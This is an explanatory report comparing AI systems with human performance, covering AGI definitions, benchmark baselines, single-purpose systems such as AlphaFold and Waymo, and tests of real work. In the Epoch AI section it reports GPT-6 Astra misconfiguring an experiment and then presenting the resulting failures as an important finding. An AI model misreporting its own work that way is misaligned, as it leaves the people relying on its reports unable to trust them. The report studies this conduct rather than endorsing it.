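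The long-term memory result is the most informative one in the table. GPT-5 by itself retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, so developers feed it long records of earlier work or let it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. However, the method doesn't settle how much outside help is fair. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the method doesn't specify whether good performance under careful prompting is enough. The review also credits the method for fixing its ten abilities before anyone tested a model, which makes it hard to drop the awkward ones later.

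The scores are also old by now. The project's own website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and several newer models have since replaced both.

### Can one number sum up a machine?

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory would earn nine points from those two abilities, the same as a system that scored 45 percent on each. But a system that can't retain anything new seems much less intelligent than one that can. It also matters which abilities count most. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for the three kinds of memory, so it would look nearly human if the first group counted more heavily and severely impaired if the second did.

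Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding at all, because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with scores of 100 and 0 on two abilities averages 50, as does one with 50 on both. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p decreases, weak scores lower the result more, and at p = 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The final score is the average result as p runs from 1 down to −1. GPT-5's final score is 24 percent, compared with Fourati's figure of 58 percent for its ordinary average. GPT-4's final score is 7 percent, compared with 27 percent.

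The idea is sensible, but the exact scores mean little. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing them with 1 percent would raise it to about 39 percent, even though the difference in GPT-5's memory would be unnoticeable. Fourati also points out that the stricter scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests, but this evidence covers only two models, and percentages on different tests are not on a common scale.

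A total score works fairly well for people because their abilities tend to rise and fall together, so someone with an excellent vocabulary usually has a decent memory as well. Machine abilities may or may not share such a common factor, but GPT-5's mix of tens and zeros shows that a total can hide large differences between abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the whole profile. They warn that a system with a total of 90 percent could still be unable to form lasting memories. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. An accounting firm, for example, may need software that remembers last month's instructions but has no use for its ability to keep a beat.

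### How the human baseline changes the verdict

All these comparisons except Legg and Hutter's need a human baseline, the score of a particular group of people measured under particular conditions. The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much a comparison depends on its baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the games described above, which the organizers had tested on nearly 500 members of the public.

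| Comparison | People | GPT-6 Astra | Who did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical finisher; Astra keeps only its own notes | 100% | 62.7% | People |
| Average tester; Astra keeps only its own notes | About 48%, on easier games | 62.7% | Probably Astra |
| Typical finisher; Astra keeps its earlier reasoning | 100% | 99.9% | About equal |
| Cost per game attempted | About $13 | About $340 to $475 | People |

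How Astra compares with people depends on which people are counted. The official baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it, which excludes those who gave up or ran out of time. The claim that people can solve every game requires only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Using the game records, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored only 48 percent on the public games. Astra played a private set that is harder for people too, so the average tester would probably have scored even lower on it. Astra's 62.7 percent is therefore well below the official human standard and probably above the average person's score.

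A model's score depends partly on the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard version lets the model keep notes, but not the reasoning behind its earlier moves. When a different version let Astra keep that reasoning, its best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. At a slightly different setting, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and summarize long histories.

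The higher score seems the fairer measure of Astra's ability, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago and the added memory contains no hints about the games. Scores obtained with software designed for particular games seem less fair. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such program that raised the model Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

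A comparison also depends on the tools and time each side is given. In a further test, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other small programs for the games. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratch paper. According to *VISTA* (2026), they had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game and had to stop after 30. The models had a limit on actions instead of time, so a careful but slow person could fail where an equally careful, slow model would not.

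Machines and people can be compared by what they cost per game. Human testers were paid $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Running Astra on the 55 games in the private set cost $26,098 with the standard software, or about $475 a game, and $18,817 for its best score, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize also compares the machine's cost with that of the electricity a brain would use, less than a tenth of a cent a game. That comparison is less useful, because the price of a model covers chips and profit as well as power, and employers can't hire a person for the price of the electricity their brain would use.

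None of the testers was an expert, so regular puzzle players would score even higher. Other tests do use experts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score about 90 percent in their own fields. That figure combines the results of many specialists, so a model that got half of the whole exam right would score well below it, yet probably above any single expert who took the whole exam.

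The human reference can change even within one study. *VISTA* uses the typical finisher for ARC's games, the median of 106 paid online volunteers for a second set of games, and the average of 16 university graduates for a set of visual puzzles.

### Is "human-level" a meaningful standard?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a better sample can't fix such problems. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up the results. Even a perfect sample would not show what general intelligence is, because people are specialists too. They are good at what their surroundings demand, such as recognizing faces and understanding hints, but bad at arithmetic that any computer can do easily. Majumdar concludes that a system is general only relative to a stated set of tasks, how often each one comes up, and the resources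 available.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar view from the way people use the term AGI. She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away but spreads out as one gets closer. Differences between definitions hardly mattered when no AI system met any of them, but they matter now that machines have met some and are still far from others. Toner recommends naming the specific milestone one means, such as AI that can do all AI research or AI that adapts as well as people do.

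The usual reply is that people are the only example of broad ability that everyone accepts, so a definition of general intelligence has to include them. Human specialization is also less rigid than the objection suggests. A bookkeeper can't do a nurse's job today, but many bookkeepers could retrain, and they can already cook, drive, comfort a friend and learn to use a new phone. Chollet's measure is meant to capture this ability to learn new skills.

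Majumdar is right that comparisons must state their tasks and resources, but this requirement does not make them meaningless. "Tall" has no absolute definition either, and doctors can still say that a child is taller than 90 percent of children the same age. For questions about the economy, the natural tasks to compare are those of a particular job, the baseline is the person who would otherwise do it, with their usual tools and deadlines, and the cost is what an employer would pay for either.

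## Where do single-purpose systems beat people, and what has that been worth?

Single-purpose systems, machines built for one kind of task, are the easiest to compare with people because everyone can agree on the task and what counts as doing it well. Some have been better than any person for decades. None of the five systems below runs a loop of self-improvement, so any benefits they have brought came without one. The size of those benefits varies enormously and has little to do with how far each system outperforms people.

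### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Free programs that run on a phone are now stronger than any human player, and chess ratings give an idea of how much stronger. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player can expect this share of the points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best programs are above 3,500 on computer chess rating lists. With a gap of 618 points, Carlsen could expect to score about 3 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. The exact number is doubtful because the programs earn their ratings by playing each other, but nobody disputes that the programs would win.

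Chess programs have had little effect on the economy. Players train with them, commentators use them to explain games, and cheats consult them in secret. But a better chess move has no value outside the game, and the programs have not taken over even professional chess, because audiences want to watch people play. The largest benefit may be indirect. Google DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, to search for faster computer code. In 2023 the new version found short sorting routines that were added to a widely used programming library.

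### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, biologists could reliably find that shape only by experiment, which takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more for one protein. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, so biologists knew the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but the structures of fewer than one in a thousand.

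AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up related sequences in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network uses many such clues to predict the protein's three-dimensional structure and gives each amino acid's position a confidence score.

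*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes AlphaFold's results in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the judges treat 90 as equal to an experiment. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. But in a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were clearly out of position. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes with a drug attached.

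Google DeepMind released AlphaFold and its first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, and a year later expanded its free database to more than 200 million. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the database. At $100,000 each, 200 million experimental structures would have cost $20 trillion, but that sum is a poor measure of the benefit because nobody would have paid for most of them. Hill and Stein studied about 547,000 proteins from a database that concentrates on scientifically important ones. Only 14 percent had any linked papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that report a structure.

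Studies of AlphaFold's effect on research output disagree. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than a baseline group in the same field, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. The study cannot show that AlphaFold caused the difference, since more productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt it. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, discloses that Google DeepMind supported it.

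Hill and Stein looked at the whole field instead and found that the number of new experimental structures barely changed after July 2021, although experimenters did use AlphaFold's predictions. Most experimenters fire X-rays at a protein crystal, and they can interpret the resulting pattern more easily if they start from a similar structure. By early 2024, those using this method on a protein with no close relative in the public archive started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

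The clearest gain was in other research on neglected proteins. AlphaFold's predictions gave biologists new information about proteins that had no experimental structure, but mostly repeated what they knew about proteins that already had one. The number of papers on the first group rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the second, and the gap had widened to 35 to 40 percent by 2024. In one case, a prediction for a little-known protein called Tmem81 led Andrea Pauli's laboratory to a cluster of three sperm proteins that recognizes the egg in zebrafish.

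Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that the experiments themselves became less exploratory. They estimate that AlphaFold raised the number of new structures by 41 percent for a protein that it predicts confidently along its whole length. But the extra structures were of proteins already in the archive. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and new kinds of fold became rarer. This is hard to reconcile with Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who found that AlphaFold's users produced more unusual structures. It is easier to reconcile with Hill and Stein, because laboratories can shift their effort between proteins without doing more in total, and biologists can write more papers about an unsolved protein without anyone determining its structure by experiment.

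Little benefit to drug development has been measured so far. Hill and Stein found no significant increase up to 2024 in published early tests of drug candidates against proteins with newly predicted structures, though their estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep much of their testing secret. One likely reason for the lack of a clear increase is that researchers must first find out what a protein does in a disease, which they cannot learn from its shape alone.

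Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet launched in 2021 to design drugs with AI, had planned its first human trials for the end of 2025. In January 2026, CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported that the target had moved to the end of 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its results as preclinical on November 17, when it announced $5 billion of new funding. Other companies are further along, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026. Even with a perfect structure, most of the work of developing a drug remains, including the trials.

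### Weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, machine-learned models are compared with older, physics-based computer models rather than with people. The physics-based models calculate how air, heat and moisture move through the atmosphere. The machine-learned models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both physics-based and AI weather models. It put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into regular operation on February 25, 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which makes many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is.

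ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based model's on most measures, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better, although it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid points are 31 kilometers apart, compared with 9 in the physics-based model, so forecasters still need the physics-based model for fine local detail. According to ECMWF, a second version of AIFS adds forecasts of waves and snow cover that also beat the physics-based model's.

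AIFS produces a forecast about ten times as fast and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. Its need for far less computing power is a break from the past, when better forecasts generally needed far more.

However, the energy saving depends partly on the older method. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models mostly rely on data from ECMWF's physics-based system, both for training and for the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. If ECMWF switched that system off to save energy, AIFS would lose its usual source of starting conditions.

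These figures measure forecast errors, and the benefit depends on what people do with the forecast. A better forecast doesn't help a farmer who would have harvested on the same day anyway. A coastal town that gets an extra day to evacuate could benefit greatly, unless the forecast also leads people to expect a weak storm.

### Breast screening

The best evidence on a single-purpose system in medicine comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI support, so it doesn't show that the program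 alone would beat a radiologist.

| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grew quickly after the screening, and others were already present at the time. They were the main concern in the trial, because dropping so many second readings might have caused more cancers to be missed.

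Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a rise of 20 percent or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore succeeded, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

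The value of the extra detections is harder to judge. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the remaining 1.2 could be cancers that the next screening would have found, and earlier treatment may help those patients. Some could be overdiagnosed, which means that patients are treated needlessly for cancers that would never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were invasive, though small and not yet in the lymph nodes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the MASAI trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

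The saving in labor is much clearer. Reading workload fell by 44 percent, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Many screening programs are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Many, including Germany's, also require two radiologists to read every mammogram, and they have to change that rule before AI can save any readings.

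### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
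| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small number, but even nine such crashes would have meant a reduction of about 84 percent. The cars have not yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

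Waymo calculated these figures itself, which is a reason for caution. But outsiders can check the calculations, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, it publishes the data behind the comparison, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

The choice of benchmark is more debatable. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Local conditions make a larger difference. The reduction in injury crashes is 90 percent in San Francisco but 65 percent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate is so much higher in San Francisco. The benchmark accounts for where in a city Waymo's cars drive but not for the time of day, although people crash more often late at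 night.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in older cars. Comparing Waymo's cars with that average is the right way to estimate what would happen if they replaced today's traffic, but it doesn't show that they are safer than a sober, attentive professional in a new car. Waymo says that no public data exist for a similar comparison with taxi drivers. The figures also exclude freeways and come from cities with almost no snow.

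The total benefit is small so far because the fleet is small. Waymo estimates that at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent one crash that would have caused serious injury or death every eight days. People in the United States drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, roughly 15,000 times as far as Waymo's cars travel in a year at that rate.

### Why a superhuman score may bring little benefit

A system's lead over people shows that people find the task hard, but it has little to do with how much a better result is worth. Of the five systems, chess programs perhaps have the largest lead and the least economic effect. The mammography program can be useful without beating a radiologist, as long as it sorts examinations reliably enough for most of them to need only one reader. A 10 percent gain in the accuracy of a weather forecast is modest, but it can affect decisions across a continent on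 the same day.

The benefit also depends on how much of the work still needs people. Driving is most of a taxi driver's job, so a self-driving car can do nearly all of it, although the company still needs staff to clean and charge the cars and help when one gets stuck. Reading mammograms is only part of a radiologist's work, and predicting a protein's shape is a smaller part of developing a drug.

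Working with a machine can change how well people perform without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI support helps doctors find more adenomas, but after they began using it routinely, they found adenomas in only 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study had no randomized control group, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on the software will find fewer adenomas when the software fails than it did before adopting it.

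Approval and adoption take longest where mistakes are dangerous and slow to appear. ECMWF can check a forecast against the actual weather within days, and it already had users for its forecasts. A taxi company has to win permission and build up a fleet place by place. In breast screening, researchers had to wait two years after the last examination to count the cancers that screening had missed, and MASAI's final results came nearly five years after its first participant joined. By then the software had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested a newer version of the program that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the old version. It gave the top score to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, the ones that screening most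 needs help with, compared with 45.0 percent for the old version.

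## How do general-purpose models compare with people?

A chess program does one thing, so a match shows how it compares with people. General-purpose models can attempt almost anything a person does at a computer, so the comparison depends on the task. The strongest models now outperform many experts on exam questions and have solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. They still do worse than a good employee when part of the job is deciding what to do.

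### Exam questions and diagnoses

| Task | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics problems | Teams averaged 19% on an easier set | 97.6% |
| Very hard questions in over 100 subjects | About 90%, with experts answering in their own fields | 74.2% |
| Unpublished calculations in theoretical physics | Typically a day or less each for a world expert | 49 of 50, for under $3 each |
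| Very hard diagnoses | 36% | 83% |
| More typical emergency diagnoses | 47% | 80% |

The mathematics problems are Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025, when the tier was new. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent for the new model. The human figure comes from a 2025 competition in which teams of strong mathematics students and experts had four and a half hours to solve easier FrontierMath problems.

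Humanity's Last Exam has questions in over 100 subjects. The best score in early 2025 was 8 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent when it could use tools.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished physics calculations, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

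The diagnosis study, which Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, was less like an exam. Physicians and Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. The physicians were generalists with access to reference materials. Specialists would probably have done better on the hardest cases, which came from the New England Journal of Medicine and involved patients a hospital would normally send to them. But the system still led by 33 percentage points on the more typical emergency cases, where the physicians' lack of specialist training is a weaker explanation for the gap. The simulated cases didn't test whether a doctor can examine a patient or calm a frightened one.

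### Open problems in mathematics

People who write exams know the answers. In 2026, AI also helped to settle questions that nobody had been able to answer:

- Prime gaps. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to lower this to 186. It also improved a result on unusually large gaps, in a term that had not changed for more than 80 years.
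- Yang–Mills theory. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure quantum version of this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The other half was still open in late November.
- The Riemann hypothesis. A proof made with AI in November settled this question about how the prime numbers are distributed, which dates from 1859.
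- The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated December 4. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

On these problems, machines have gone further than the best mathematicians had in decades of trying, but they built on earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. People had also stated each problem exactly, and a proof is much easier to check than to find. Few jobs come with such precise questions or such a reliable way to recognize the answer.

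### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, the evaluation organization, measures tasks by how long they take people. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. A review of the method on the blog emptysqua.re explains how METR timed the human testers, who could earn extra for speed or success. The calculation has four steps:

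1. People attempt each software task, with a limit of eight hours.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
3. Models attempt the same tasks without a time limit.
4. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

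The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a two-hour task, 50 percent on an eight-hour task and 20 percent on a 32-hour task. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean the model is reliable on work of that length. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model takes, which is often far less time than a person would need.

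GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that pace, it would have reached nearly seven hours by November 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least that fast.

The method is biased against the models because it leaves out the people who failed. Suppose nine of ten people give up on a task and the tenth finishes in an hour. The task then counts as one hour long, although most people couldn't do it. A model that finishes it gets credit for only an hour's work, and one that fails seems to have failed at something fairly easy. More importantly, software tasks with a definite right answer are tidier than most work.

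Success rates at OpenAI suggest how much the tidiness of tasks matters. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures, with three and six hours as typical lengths, gives a horizon of a little over two hours. That is several times shorter than the horizon for tidy software tasks, though the comparison is rough because the figures are estimates of success on a company's own work.

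### Work that people are paid for

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wider range of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's version with an expert's, without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons, and by December another did so in about 71 percent. OpenAI has since developed a second version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra.

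These win rates partly reflect the graders' taste. The newsletter Justified Posteriors reports that GDPval's human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 70 percent of the time. If each grader independently picks the truly better piece with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7, which makes q about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would win only about 82 percent of the comparisons. The newsletter also reports that 2.7 percent of the models' losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GDPval grades finished documents, whereas much office work consists of meetings and coordination with colleagues.

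The Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on 240 entire freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. A project counted as a success if a reasonable client would accept the work. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, Rachyl Jones (2025) reported in the Semafor article *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested. But only a month before that result, models had nearly matched professionals on GDPval, so two tests of "real work" can give very different results when one uses whole projects and the other uses single documents with clear instructions.

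The comparison also depends on the standard for acceptable work. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI's work from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the work was usable without edits, and in late 2025 models reached it on about 65 percent of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50 percent, however much time they had.

FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's change to a program is good enough for the project's maintainer to accept, which means that it must fit the existing code as well as run. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Models also have difficulty being consistent. IBTimes UK reports that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

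### Unfamiliar games and household chores

ARC-AGI-3 uses short games without instructions to test whether a model can work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra matched the human standard on these games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Longer games are harder for models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards and plan many moves ahead.

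| Version of the game | Best model tested | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, base difficulty | 98% of games won | Not given |
| Original, hardest difficulty | 20% | 85% |
| 2026 sequel, hardest difficulty | 35% | 95% |

Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. The models might have learned the original game from the many online guides to it, so Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, which they knew less about. Their higher score on the sequel doesn't mean that they played it better, because its hardest setting is easier than the original's. The human figures are for top players, and an ordinary player would lose far more often.

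People's advantage is greatest in physical work. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Liz Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse perfectly, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

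Some of this weakness comes from the control software. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10. The average AI cost fell from $164 to $13, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, though most people could do the job in a few seconds.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

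Epoch AI, which runs many of the tests above, also tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents several of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. The group then built a larger test and ran it in October and November.

The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centers and designing research. Six models each received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

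Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why this doesn't mean that AI can do 65 percent of the job. A model may meet the easy requirements and miss the ones that make the work useful, and someone still has to find and fix every mistake.

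In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. A human designer produced a simple one.

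In November, Epoch AI ran another round of tests on six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to correct themselves.

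The result is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstate how well models do Epoch AI's work, but weaker evidence about jobs in general. The test is small, and its tasks come from one research group. The models also had a single attempt, whereas most employees can show a draft to a colleague and revise it. In addition, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task, which its employees now partly automate, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If the group drops tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail.

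Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, ran less formal trials and reached a more favorable verdict. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to find planned park and water projects that equipment sellers might want to know about. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it, but he stopped the trial before learning whether the model could run the business.

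Its weaknesses were in judgment. When Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course, the model first made an accurate but joyless one with tests. It also wrote a research paper with a clever design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It could fix such problems in minutes, but Mollick had to point them out first. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

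### Do models already have human-level intelligence?

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made the case in Nature in February, before most of the results above. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, and the philosophy blog Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, set out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

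1. General intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It requires both breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence.
3. No individual is perfect or can do every task. General intelligence therefore can't require perfection or universal mastery. It doesn't require a humanlike brain or superhuman ability either.
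4. People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Machines deserve the same treatment.
5. Models hold ordinary conversations, win gold medals at mathematical olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. People credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
6. So current models have general intelligence.

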